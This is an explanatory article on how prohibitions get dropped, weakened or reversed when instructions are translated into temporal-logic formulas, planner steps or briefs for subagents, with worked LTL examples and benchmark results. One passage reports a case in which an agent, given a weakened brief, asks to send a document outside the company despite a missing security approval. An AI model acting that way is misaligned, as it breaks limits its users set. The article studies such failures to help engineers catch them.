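# How prohibitions are lost when instructions become temporal-logic formulas, subtask plans and briefs for other agents

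## What a prohibition requires, and why losing one goes unnoticed

People who give work to a robot or a software agent tend to say both what to get done and what must not happen on the way. An instruction of the second kind, such as "never enter the ward" or "do not share the file without approval", is a prohibition. Before the agent acts, a program usually rewrites the whole instruction into a form that the next program can use. The agent then follows the rewritten form, so a prohibition that was dropped in the rewriting no longer affects what it does.

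For robots, the rewritten form is often a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how a situation changes over time, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Such a formula is useful because control software can combine it with a model of the robot to compute a controller whose every run satisfies the formula. But Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* that most users cannot write one. A translator, now often a language model, therefore produces the formula from the user's sentence.

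Other systems skip the logic and use a language model as a planner to turn the instruction into an ordered list of subtasks or actions. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues built a basic planner for household robots that works one action at a time. It proposes an action, matches it to something the robot can do, and adds it to the prompt before choosing the next. This method needs no formal language and draws on what the model has already learned about kitchens and fridges.

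When several agents share a job, a managing agent rewrites the instructions as briefs, which tell the other agents their subtasks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a 2025 account by the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent splits a query into subtasks and gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. Delegating this way keeps the clutter of each subtask out of the main conversation and lets subtasks run in parallel. But according to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent passes it only a prompt string. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far.) A prohibition that the user gave the parent therefore reaches an ordinary subagent only if the parent includes it in that string or somebody has built it into the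 subagent's own standing instructions or tool permissions.

It is easiest to say exactly what a loss is in the case of formulas.

### Traces and formulas

Take the instruction "Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock, and never enter the ward". The robot starts at the dock with the sample on board, in a building with five places:

```
dock ──── ward ──── lab
  │                  │
hall ───────────── lobby
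```

Each line is one step. The whole errand, out and back, takes four steps through the ward and six steps around it.

An atomic proposition is a basic fact that is true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the ward", or *ward* for short. A trace is the sequence of states the robot passes through. LTL traces go on forever, so assume that the robot stays at the dock once it has finished and the last state simply repeats. The two obvious traces are then

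- through the ward: dock, ward, lab, ward, dock, dock, …
- around the ward: dock, hall, lobby, lab, lobby, hall, dock, dock, …

A formula allows some traces and forbids the rest. Besides the ordinary ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"), LTL has operators that look along the trace:

- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state. F lab is true of both traces.
- G p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state. G ¬ward is true of the trace around the ward and false of the one through it.
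- X p, "next p": p holds in the next state. X ward is true at the start of the trace through the ward.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that. ¬lab U lobby ("stay out of the lab until you reach the lobby") is true of the trace around the ward. It is false of the other one, which never reaches the lobby.

The instruction becomes F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward. The clause before the outer "and" is the errand, and the clause after it is the prohibition. F dock is inside the brackets so that the robot must visit the dock after the lab. The robot starts at the dock, so F dock on its own is true from the first state, and a robot that drove to the lab and stayed there would satisfy F lab ∧ F dock.

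Formula A entails formula B if B allows every trace that A allows. So F(lab ∧ F dock) entails F lab, since a robot can't return from the lab without having been there. F lab does not entail F(lab ∧ F dock), because the robot that stays in the lab satisfies only F lab. Two formulas are equivalent if they allow exactly the same traces. For example, G ¬ward ("always not in the ward") and ¬F ward ("not eventually in the ward") express the same prohibition. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct when it is equivalent to the formula the user intended.

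### One moment fulfils a goal, one moment breaks a prohibition

Suppose someone watches the robot and tries to judge each clause as the steps come in. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, study a version of LTL made for this situation. A clause counts as true once every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy it, and as false once no continuation could. Until then the verdict stays open. Applied to the errand, that gives:

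| Trace so far | F(lab ∧ F dock) | G ¬ward |
|---|---|---|
| dock | open | open |
| dock, ward | open | false |
| dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | true | false |
| dock, hall, lobby, lab | open | open |
| dock, hall, lobby, lab, lobby, hall, dock | true | open |

In the last row, the robot has done everything right, but the verdict on the prohibition is still open because the robot could drive into the ward tomorrow. A finite period of good behaviour can't prove a "never", just as a finite delay can't disprove an "eventually".

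Logicians call a formula like G ¬ward a safety formula and one like F ward a co-safety formula. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives the usual definitions. Every trace that violates a safety formula has a "bad prefix", an opening stretch after which nothing can repair the violation, and every trace that satisfies a co-safety formula has a "good prefix", after which nothing can undo the success. Negation swaps the two. The step through the ward door that would fulfil an order to visit the ward is the same step that breaks an order to stay out. (Some goals have no such moment. A patrol that must visit a room again and again forever is never finished. But errands do.)

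This affects how each clause can be checked. Seeing the robot at the dock after it has been in the lab is enough to confirm the errand. Checking the prohibition requires a record of every state. Both traces above end in the same place, so inspecting the final state can't distinguish them. Real runs do end, and someone with the full log can then determine whether the robot obeyed the prohibition, provided they know to look for the ward.

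### Why nothing complains when the clause is gone

Now let the translator drop the second clause and return F(lab ∧ F dock). In the semantics that Amjad and colleagues set out, "and" is the intersection of sets of traces:

allowed(A ∧ B) = allowed(A) ∩ allowed(B) ⊆ allowed(A)

Deleting B can therefore only enlarge the set of allowed traces, or at best leave it as it was. On the map, leaving aside detours and doubling back, there are two ways out and two ways home, which makes four possible trips, of four, five, five and six steps. The full formula allows only the six-step trip. The shortened one allows all four. (The rule holds for clauses at the outermost level. Deleting a condition inside a rule can do the opposite: "if there is gas and it is night, stay out of the ward" becomes stricter without "and it is night".)

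The shortened formula is well formed, so it passes a syntax check, and it is also achievable. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) work with specifications made of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must deliver. They state that adding guarantees to an unachievable specification leaves it unachievable. It follows that deleting a guarantee from an achievable specification leaves it achievable, so a planner that could carry out the full instruction can always carry out the shortened one.

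If the translator instead mixes up two rooms and writes G ¬lab for G ¬ward, the planner fails, because no trace can both visit the lab and never be in it, and somebody investigates. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes the same asymmetry in synthesis tools, which build a controller from a specification. If the specification requires too much, the tool can't build a controller, so the problem is detected. If it requires too little, the tool still builds one and fills in the unspecified behavior without reporting how. For example, suppose two processes share a resource, and the specification requires that the controller never grant access to both at once and eventually answer every request. One controller that satisfies it gives the processes access in turns, whether or not they have requested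 it.

Deleting a prohibition can even look like a repair. The running example in Maoz and Shalom is a three-floor lift that must keep visiting every floor but must not move up when there are no requests. If nobody ever presses a button, no controller can do both. They find six minimal sets of conflicting guarantees, and the ban on moving up without a request is in all six. Removing that ban is the only single deletion that makes the specification achievable, so an engineer or a language model told to make the specification work would see it as the first thing to cut.

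Testing may not reveal the loss either. The trip through the ward passes a test that checks only whether the sample reached the lab and the robot returned. It may even score higher than the trip that avoids the ward. A common score for navigation, success weighted by path length, multiplies success (1 or 0) by L\*/max(L\*, L), where L is the distance travelled and L\* is a reference length. If L\* is the shortest route on the map, four steps, the trip through the ward scores 1 and the trip around it scores 4/6, about 0.67. If L\* is the shortest *permitted* route, six steps, both score 1.

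Measurements on real planners show the same gap. In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues ran the planner described above, using GPT-4, on 20 simulated household tasks. Each task had up to five constraints and could be completed without breaking them. One version of the planner never received the constraints, as if the prohibitions had been deleted, and its success rate alone would not have revealed the loss. On tasks about the order of visiting rooms, it reached the goal in 90% of runs but stayed within the constraints in 38%. On tasks with objects, the figures were 94% and 30%.

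A newer benchmark, *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), found a more extreme gap, though for a different reason. Eight vision-language models steered through simulated city streets. They reached the destination in 94.4% of episodes, but in only 0.7% did they reach it without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation. The gap shows that a high success rate can hide frequent safety failures. It isn't evidence of lost prohibitions, because the models had the traffic rules in front of them at every step, and in the densest scenes most collisions happened while a model was still deciding and the pedestrians kept moving.

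Scoring the prohibition separately fixes the test. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents in business systems, does this for 165 tasks that declare a forbidden action, a forbidden argument or a protected piece of data. The model with the highest score on these negative checks, 95.2%, ranked 14th overall. Compliance alone is also a poor guide, since an agent that did nothing would pass every negative check.

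But somebody has to write the negative check, and if they work from the shortened formula, no test will mention the ward. *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, a case study at the telecoms company Nortel, describes a password component whose specification gave no maximum password length. A malicious caller could crash the system by entering a very long password, and the tests missed the fault because they came from the same incomplete specification.

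A planner that looks for the shortest route takes the robot through the ward every time. Once the clause is gone, the four-step trip is the best allowed trip, and a better planner finds it more reliably. Losing other prohibitions probably has similar effects, since people mostly forbid things that someone might otherwise have a reason to do. In a building where the ward was at the end of a side corridor, deleting the same clause would have no observable effect, so a test there would not reveal the problem in this building.

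### Omission, weakening and reversal

Deletion is the simplest loss, but a prohibition can also survive in a damaged state.

- Omission: the clause is absent. F(lab ∧ F dock).
- Weakening: a clause about the ward remains but rules out less. F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ (¬ward U lab) keeps the robot out of the ward only until it reaches the lab.
- Reversal: the forbidden thing becomes a requirement. F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ward sends the robot to the ward.

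| Formula | Shortest allowed trip | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | dock, hall, lobby, lab, lobby, hall, dock | 6 |
| Omission | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | 4 |
| Weakening | dock, hall, lobby, lab, ward, dock | 5 |
| Reversal | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | 4 |

Weakening may be the hardest of these to spot by watching. The robot takes the long way round for the first three steps, as it would if it were following the prohibition, and cuts through only on the way home. Omission and reversal produce the same trip as each other on this map. They differ in the building with the side corridor, where omission is harmless but reversal makes the robot go out of its way to do the forbidden thing.

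Whether a reversed prohibition goes unnoticed depends on how the formula happens to be written. Dropping the ¬ from G ¬ward gives G ward, "always be in the ward", which conflicts with the visit to the lab, so the planner reports failure. If the same prohibition is written as ¬F ward, dropping the ¬ gives F ward, "be in the ward at some point", which is easy to satisfy.

A rewritten formula keeps the prohibition in full exactly when it entails G ¬ward, and in all of these cases it does not. Entailing G ¬ward is a weaker requirement than being equivalent to the original. For example, F lab ∧ G ¬ward is a wrong translation because it omits the return to the dock, but it still forbids entering the ward. A translator's accuracy, measured by equivalence, is therefore a different measure from its rate of keeping prohibitions. Prohibitions with conditions or time limits need other formulas in place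 of G ¬ward, but the test is still entailment.

Plans and briefs are ordinary text, so they don't define an exact set of allowed traces, but one can still ask which courses of action they leave open. The plan "1. Go to the lab. 2. Go to the dock." omits the prohibition on entering the ward, while "Avoid the ward where practical" weakens it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone may send it outside the company. The note to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and still requests that the document be sent. The note had kept the approval but dropped the requirement that it come before sending, so a search for the word "approval" would not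 have revealed the loss.

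## Choosing the right formula for each kind of prohibition

Checking whether a translation kept a prohibition requires a correct formula to compare it with. For "never enter the ward", that formula is G ¬ward. The correct formula is harder to work out when people forbid something only for a limited time, only beyond a certain number of times, or except under some condition.

Engineers can start from the catalogue in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019). Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues extracted 245 plain-language mission requirements from 306 robotics papers and sorted the recurring ones into 22 patterns, each with a template formula. Six of these are "avoidance" patterns. "Never" is global avoidance, "not before" is past avoidance, "not after" is future avoidance, and "at most n times" is upper restricted avoidance. The other two, "at least n times" and "exactly n times",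 require visits, so neither is purely a prohibition. An older collection by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues covers software in general. According to Chechik and Păun, in *Events in Property Patterns*, over 90% of the more than 500 properties that Dwyer's group analysed fit one of the collection's patterns.

### Eight kinds of prohibition

The formulas below use two more symbols. A → B means "if A, then B", and is false only where A is true and B is false. A W B, "weak until", means that A holds until B does, or forever if B never does. As before, the last state of each trace repeats. In a state written "ward+nurse", the robot and a nurse are both in the ward.

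| Kind | Instruction | Formula | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never be in the ward | G ¬ward | dock, hall, lobby, lab | dock, ward, lab |
| Not before | Stay out of the ward before you have been to the lab | ¬ward W lab | dock, hall, lobby, lab, ward, dock | dock, ward, lab |
| Not after | Stay out of the ward after you have been to the lab | G(lab → G ¬ward) | dock, ward, lab, lobby | dock, hall, lobby, lab, ward, dock |
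| Not while | Stay out of the ward while visitors are there | G(visitors → ¬ward) | dock+visitors, dock, ward, lab | dock, ward+visitors, lab |
| Not both | Don't visit both the ward and the lobby | ¬(F ward ∧ F lobby) | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | dock, ward, lab, lobby, hall, dock |
| At most twice | Visit the ward at most twice | ¬F(ward ∧ X F(ward ∧ X F ward)) | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | dock, ward, dock, ward, lab, ward, dock |
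| Unless | Stay out of the ward unless a nurse is there | G(¬nurse → ¬ward) | dock, ward+nurse, lab | dock, ward, lab |
| Only if | Be in the ward only if the alarm is ringing | G(ward → alarm) | dock, ward+alarm, lab | dock, ward, lab |

"Not while", "unless" and "only if" are variants of one rule. "Stay out unless a nurse is there" and "be there only if a nurse is" have the same formula, because G(¬nurse → ¬ward) is equivalent to G(ward → nurse). The direction of the arrow matters, though. G(nurse → ward) requires the robot to be in the ward whenever a nurse is, which the instruction doesn't ask for, and allows it to enter when no nurse is there, which the instruction forbids.

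"Not both" is ambiguous in English. If the rule in the table is meant to stop the robot carrying germs from the ward to the lobby, it applies to the whole trip. Someone thinking of a single moment would write G ¬(ward ∧ lobby), "never be in both at once". The rooms on this map don't overlap, so that formula is true of every trace and forbids nothing. It is the right form for facts that can be true at the same time. *Absence Property Pattern*, a page on Dwyer's pattern for "never", recommends handling such combinations by defining the forbidden state appropriately. The online version of Menghi's catalogue at TU Wien notes that a robot can be in two places at once if one contains the other, such as a room and the area around it.

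The formula for "at most twice" needs three copies of the location. The template nests n copies inside ¬F(…), and without the ¬ the same nesting is the catalogue's pattern for "at least n times". Negating "at least three times" gives "at most twice". The page at TU Wien illustrates the template with "at most 3 times", and a reader who therefore sets n to 3 gets a formula that forbids the third visit.

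The template also counts time steps, where most people would count visits. A robot that waits in the ward for three steps breaks the limit on its first visit. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online list of formulas for Dwyer's patterns, has a version that counts visits:

¬ward W (ward W (¬ward W (ward W G ¬ward)))

From left to right, this means the robot is out, in, out, in, then out for good, and it may stay at any stage forever. The choice of formula matters more when the software records states more often. If it logs the robot's position ten times a second, the nested-F version forbids even one ordinary crossing. In *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, Păun and Chechik call a formula "closed under stuttering" if repeating a state never changes the verdict. They note that any formula without X has this property, so the chain of weak untils, which has no X, has it too.

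A catalogue of patterns doesn't settle which one a given sentence needs. Menghi and colleagues tested theirs on 436 requirements of all kinds, not just prohibitions, nearly all from the files of a robot development tool. Two team members independently chose patterns for each requirement. In 66 cases at least one of them found no suitable pattern, and in 102 at least one found the wording ambiguous. The remaining 268 seemed clear to both, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these, or 42%. A benchmark with a single reference formula per sentence could easily have marked one of the two team members wrong.

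### Near misses for "never"

Several formulas use the same few symbols as G ¬ward and mean something else. The table shows which traces each one allows.

| Trace | G ¬ward | F ¬ward | ¬G ward | F(lab ∧ G ¬ward) | G(lab → G ¬ward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock, hall, lobby, lab, lobby, hall, dock | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| dock, ward, lab, lobby, hall, dock | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
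| dock, hall, lobby, lab, ward, dock | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| dock, ward, lab, ward, lab, lobby, hall, dock | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| dock, hall, dock | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ward, ward, ward, … | no | no | no | no | yes |

F ¬ward ("at some point, be out of the ward") and ¬G ward ("don't always be in the ward") are equivalent, and they forbid only starting in the ward and never leaving. A robot that begins at the dock satisfies both before it moves. This is easy to miss when skimming, because both formulas contain a "not", a temporal operator and the name of the right room.

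F(lab ∧ G ¬ward) is harder to catch because it does restrict the robot. A misplaced bracket can produce this error by turning F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward into F(lab ∧ F dock ∧ G ¬ward). The ban then applies only from some visit to the lab onward, so the robot can carry the sample to the lab through the ward and return to the dock by the longer route that avoids it. This trip takes five steps, while following the full instruction takes six.

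The word "some" also matters, because F(lab ∧ G ¬ward) allows the fourth trace, in which the robot leaves the lab, crosses the ward, returns to the lab and only then stays out of the ward. The second visit to the lab meets the condition. G(lab → G ¬ward), the correct formula for "not after", starts the ban at the first visit. F(lab ∧ G ¬ward) also requires the robot to visit the lab, so it rejects a harmless trip to the hall and back, which G(lab → G ¬ward) allows.

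### "Until", with and without a promise

In the formulas for "Stay out of the ward until it is cleaned", *cleaned* means that someone has cleaned the ward. The operator U, "strong until", requires its second part, here *cleaned*, to happen at some point. Weak until, W, drops that requirement. Chechik and Păun define A W B as G A ∨ (A U B), where ∨ is "or". The conditional form in the last column of this table looks much like the other two forms.

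| Trace | ¬ward U cleaned | ¬ward W cleaned | F cleaned → (¬ward U cleaned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock, dock+cleaned, ward+cleaned | yes | yes | yes |
| dock, ward, lab+cleaned | no | no | no |
| dock, hall, lobby, lab (nobody ever cleans) | no | yes | yes |
| dock, ward, lab (nobody ever cleans) | no | no | yes |

The weak form fits the instruction best, since the speaker asked the robot only to stay out, not to get the ward cleaned. The strong form entails the weak one, so it keeps the full prohibition, but it also requires that the ward be cleaned. If the robot can call the cleaners, a planner will have it call them. If only the staff can decide to clean, no controller can guarantee that it happens, so the specification becomes unachievable and it is again tempting to delete the ban.

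The conditional form is the dangerous one because it lets the robot enter the ward if nobody ever cleans it. It is also easy to write by mistake, because the weak form can be written as F ward → (¬ward U cleaned), which differs only in the word after the first F. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists the weak form under "S precedes P" and the conditional form under "P is false before R", so someone looking up "not before" could find either.

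Published catalogues disagree on whether to use strong or weak until. Menghi and colleagues use strong until in their past avoidance template, but their example is a conditional sentence: if the robot enters one location, it should not have visited another before. A robot that goes to neither place obeys the sentence but violates the formula. Schön and colleagues also use strong until for "avoid until" in their pattern library, and note that Dwyer's version is weak. If a benchmark's reference formula is strong, a translator that returns the weak form counts as wrong, even though the weak form is arguably the better reading. The difference disappears when another clause already requires the awaited event. In the errand, the robot has to reach the lab anyway, so ¬ward U lab and ¬ward W lab impose the same requirement.

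With either operator, the ban ends permanently at the first cleaning. If the robot should also stay out whenever the ward gets dirty again, the rule is a "not while", written G(dirty → ¬ward).

### Entering the ward and being in it

Suppose the instruction "never enter the ward" arrives while the robot is in the ward. G ¬ward is false in the first state, so every plan fails, including driving straight out. The planner at least reports the failure, but whoever investigates may conclude that the clause must be removed.

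"Never enter" forbids going from outside the ward to inside it. Păun and Chechik call such a change an edge and write it ¬A ∧ X A, which means that A is false now and true in the next state. The prohibition is therefore G ¬(¬ward ∧ X ward), or equivalently G(¬ward → X ¬ward), which reads "whenever you are outside, be outside at the next step as well".

| Trace | Never be in: G ¬ward | Never enter: G(¬ward → X ¬ward) | Leave and never return: F ¬ward ∧ G(¬ward → X ¬ward) |
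|---|---|---|---|
| dock, hall, lobby, lab | yes | yes | yes |
| dock, ward, lab | no | no | no |
| ward, dock | no | yes | yes |
| ward, ward, ward, … | no | yes | no |
| ward, dock, ward, lab | no | no | no |

The three formulas agree for a robot that starts outside, which is probably why Menghi and colleagues can describe G ¬l₁ as "avoid entering" without trouble in most missions. Chechik and Păun list separate formulas for the state and for the edge.

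Taken literally, "never enter" lets a robot that is already in the ward stay there forever. A person who gives that order to such a robot most likely wants it to leave and not come back. F ¬ward, though useless as a translation of "never", adds the requirement to leave, but it sets no deadline. X G ¬ward, "be out from the next step on", does set one. The robot can meet it on this map, where the ward is one step from the dock, but could not in a building where the way out took two steps.

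The same distinction affects prohibitions with conditions. "Enter only if a nurse is there" could mean G(ward → nurse), which requires a nurse to be there whenever the robot is in the ward, or G((¬ward ∧ X ward) → X nurse), which requires one only at the moment of entry. In the trace dock, ward+nurse, ward, lab, the nurse leaves while the robot is still inside, so the trace violates the first formula but satisfies the second. The second formula needs the X before *nurse* because ¬ward ∧ X ward is true in the state just before the robot enters. Without that X, the formula would check for the nurse while the robot was still at the dock.

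### How often people write the wrong formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how well people handle LTL, in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university wrote questions and answered one another's, which gave the team a set of questions that people get wrong. In the later rounds, the team gave a selection of these to 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were short and concerned a panel with three coloured lights or, in the last round, a robotic locomotive.

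| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Wrong answers, LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English-to-LTL answers with a missing or extra "always" | 47 | 7 | 10 |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. For a rough comparison on different sentences, the two large cloud models that Schön and colleagues tested in 2026 got 3% to 27% of formulas wrong, depending on the benchmark.

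The most common error when writing formulas was a missing "always", and for prohibitions it is a particularly bad one. Here is what it does on the map:

- G ¬ward becomes ¬ward, which bans the ward only in the first state.
- G(ward → nurse) becomes ward → nurse, which also applies only in the first state.
- G(lab → G ¬ward) becomes lab → G ¬ward if the outer G is missing, and then applies only to a robot that starts in the lab.
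- G(lab → G ¬ward) becomes G(lab → ¬ward) if the inner G is missing. That forbids being in the ward while in the lab, which is impossible anyway.

All four damaged formulas are true of every trace that starts at the dock, so the prohibition is completely lost, although each formula still mentions the ward.

One of the five English sentences was a prohibition: "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row." A correct answer is G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red). For every question in every round, Greenman and colleagues received at least one answer that was missing an "always". Without the outer G, the light is restricted only in the first three states and may stay on forever after that.

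Some of these mistakes may come partly from English itself. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon reviewed the mistakes from the last two rounds and found that 12 of 15 by researchers and 12 of 25 by students fit known features of everyday speech. Most of these involved sentences that can describe either a single occasion or a habit, such as "The door will open when you approach". Speakers rely on context to make clear which they mean. LTL has no such context, so a writer who hears "every time" still has to add the G ("always"). Gordon did the labelling alone and acknowledges that some of the mistakes could be plain slips. Clearer wording alone is unlikely to prevent these mistakes, since two of the five sentences began with "whenever" and people still left out the "always".

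People also misread "until". Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 treated strong until as weak. Someone who does this could approve ¬ward U cleaned without noticing that it requires a cleaning. *Eventually, Understanding*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues), illustrates another misreading with "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". Listeners expect the robot to leave once the battery is full, but U only lifts the restriction. A writer who puts that expectation into the ward rule gets ¬ward U (ward ∧ cleaned), which requires the robot to enter the ward.

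These error rates are for whole formulas, and Greenman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it meant the same as the expected one. They classed 18 wrong answers from the 57 students as sensible readings of the English, and reworded some questions before the next round. The participants also had no scenario to work in and no solver to show them which traces their formula allowed. Only one of the five sentences was a prohibition, so the study gives a human baseline for translation accuracy, but not for how often people keep a "never".

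## How translators build a formula, and where the prohibition drops out

Many translators work in steps, and any step can lose the prohibition. Later steps may then correctly process a sentence or formula that no longer contains it.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, separate three steps that earlier papers often ran together. Lifting finds the phrases that name facts and replaces each with a placeholder. Grounding matches each placeholder to a proposition that the system knows. Translation turns the sentence into a formula, which means choosing the operators for each clause and then assembling the clauses. For the errand, the steps look like this:

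```
Instruction   Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock,
              and never enter the ward.
Lifting       prop_1, then prop_2, and never prop_3.
Grounding     prop_1 = lab    prop_2 = dock    prop_3 = ward
Operators     F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2)    G ¬prop_3
Assembly      F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward
```

Some translators do the grounding last. Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) explain in *NL2TL* that lifting helps because sentences about robots, circuits and office email have much the same structure once the placeholders are in, so a model trained in one field can translate in another.

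Here is one fault for each step:

| Step | Faulty output | Resulting formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | "prop_1, then prop_2, and prop_3" | F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ward |
| Grounding | prop_3 = hall | F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬hall |
| Operators | F ¬prop_3 | F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ¬ward |
| Assembly | the second clause is missing | F(lab ∧ F dock) |

All four formulas have the same shortest trip (dock, ward, lab, ward, dock), so watching the robot would not show which step failed. The grounding fault is particularly bad because it bans the hall, which is the only way round the ward, and so forces the robot into the ward.

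Language models do make lifting errors of this kind. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, had GPT-4o copy a sentence with placeholders in the right positions, and it dropped the word "eventually". They attribute this to the model's tendency to make a sentence sound more natural. A "never" could disappear the same way. Pronouns cause another kind of lifting error. In "go past the ward but don't enter it", the ban isn't tied to any place unless the lifting step connects "it" to the ward. Chen and colleagues list pronouns as a limitation of their system.

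Grounding can fail when an instruction uses a synonym. Chen and colleagues used one robot dataset that pairs "move to the blue room without entering a lime room" with the formula F blue_room ∧ G ¬green_room. If the grounding step doesn't map "lime" to green and instead creates a new proposition, *lime_room*, no sensor will make that proposition true, so G ¬lime_room holds on every trace and forbids nothing.

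Choosing operators and assembling clauses seems harder than identifying the propositions. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems and asked GPT-4o to translate each one directly into a formula. The model found 98.5% of the propositions but got only 49 of the 112 formulas right.

### The trap in "avoid the ward"

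In "never enter the ward", the negation is a separate word, so the lifting step can leave it outside the placeholder. Chen and colleagues teach the model this with examples in its prompt. It should lift only "drop pear" from "never drop pear".

"Avoid the ward" is harder because a single verb contains the negation. A lifting step that takes each verb with its object will turn the whole phrase into prop_3, and the lifted sentence becomes "prop_1, then prop_2, and prop_3". Nothing in it tells the next step that prop_3 is a prohibition. What happens then depends on the operator and the grounding:

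| Operator | prop_3 becomes *avoid_ward*, meaning "not in the ward" | prop_3 becomes *ward* |
|---|---|---|
| G | G avoid_ward: the ban survives | G ward: no plan exists |
| F | F avoid_ward: already true at the dock | F ward: the robot must enter the ward |

F is a natural guess, since the other two placeholders are things to do at some point. If the system's only propositions are the five places on the map, the closest match to "avoid the ward" is *ward*. Together, these choices turn the ban into an order to visit the ward.

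English, Walker and colleagues deliberately built this ambiguity into their benchmark, VLTL-Bench. It covers a warehouse, a set of traffic lights, and a search-and-rescue robot, with more than 7,000 sentences for each. The search-and-rescue robot has an action called "avoid", so the word sometimes names a proposition and sometimes expresses "always not". For "stay away from the active gas leak holds in the step after that", the reference formula contains the proposition avoid(active_gas_leak) and no negation. In "This controller must always avoid prop_1", the word is part of the phrase that expresses the operators.

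So the right translation depends on the system's vocabulary. If a robot has the proposition avoid(active_gas_leak), treating the phrase as one fact is correct, provided that somebody has written code that makes the proposition true only when the robot is clear of the leak. A translator trained on that robot could learn this habit and carry it over to a robot that has only place names, where it loses the prohibition.

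The benchmark scores each step separately. These are the best results for each one:

| | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation, given correct lifting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding: every proposition in the sentence correct | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Whole pipeline | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

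Grounding was clearly the weakest step. But several of these figures need care when the question is whether a ban survived.

The lifting score gives partial credit. If the correct phrase is "enter the ward" and the model lifts "never enter the ward", three of the four words overlap, so the model scores 75% even though the error may lose the prohibition.

A small model fine-tuned with the NL2TL method got the perfect translation score. All the sentences in VLTL-Bench come from 43 templates, so the model had probably seen every sentence structure in training. GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, got 88% to 92% of the same formulas right with prompts from nl2spec, another translator.

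The pipeline scores probably come from a test that incorrect formulas can pass. The warehouse score is 46.2%, but that many formulas can't be correct if the grounding was right for only 13.0% of sentences. Each sentence in VLTL-Bench comes with one trace that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it. Across the three translators tested, eight of the nine pipeline scores are identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both traces, and the ninth is within a point. A formula without the ban can pass that test. Suppose the satisfying trace for the errand goes around the ward and the violating one is "dock, hall, dock", which never reaches the lab. F(lab ∧ F dock) omits the ban but gives the right verdict on both.

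The benchmark includes "avoid" sentences that are easy to mistranslate, but English, Walker and colleagues don't report separate results for them, so the published scores don't show how often translators got them wrong. Search and rescue was no harder overall than the other two scenarios.

### Rewriting the sentence or labelling it

One way to prevent a dropped "never" is to stop the model from rewriting the sentence. The translator that English, Simon and colleagues built, called GraFT, uses a small language model to give every word a number instead. Zero means that the word isn't part of any fact, and words with the same number belong to the same fact. The correct labels for the errand would be:

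```
Take the sample to the lab, then return to the dock, and never enter the ward
1    1   1      1  1   1    0    2      2  2   2     0   0     3     3   3
```

The program then replaces each numbered phrase with a placeholder and leaves the other words unchanged. Since the model outputs only numbers, it can't delete "never". The model can also give the word "it" the same number as the place "it" refers to. On three datasets, the model labelled 97% to nearly 100% of sentences correctly, while GPT-4o, which inserted the placeholders by rewriting each sentence, got 86% to 95% right.

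Labelling doesn't remove the "avoid" trap, though. If the label under "never" changes from 0 to 3, the negation disappears into the placeholder, just as it does with "avoid the ward". Lang2LTL, another modular translator, replaces each fact with a single descriptive word, according to English, Simon and colleagues. A word like "ward" is easier to check by eye than "prop_3", but it can hide the negation in the same way, as in "Take the sample to the lab, return to the dock, and ward".

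A translator can also learn from its training data to drop negations. To build a training set, Chen and colleagues generated random formulas and had GPT-3 describe each one in English. One formula began with "not prop_1", but GPT-3 described that part as "the scenario in which (prop_1) happens". Human annotators changed "happens" to "does not happen". They spent about 150 hours correcting some 15,000 pairs of formulas and descriptions, and models trained on the corrected data were about ten percentage points more accurate than models trained on the raw data.

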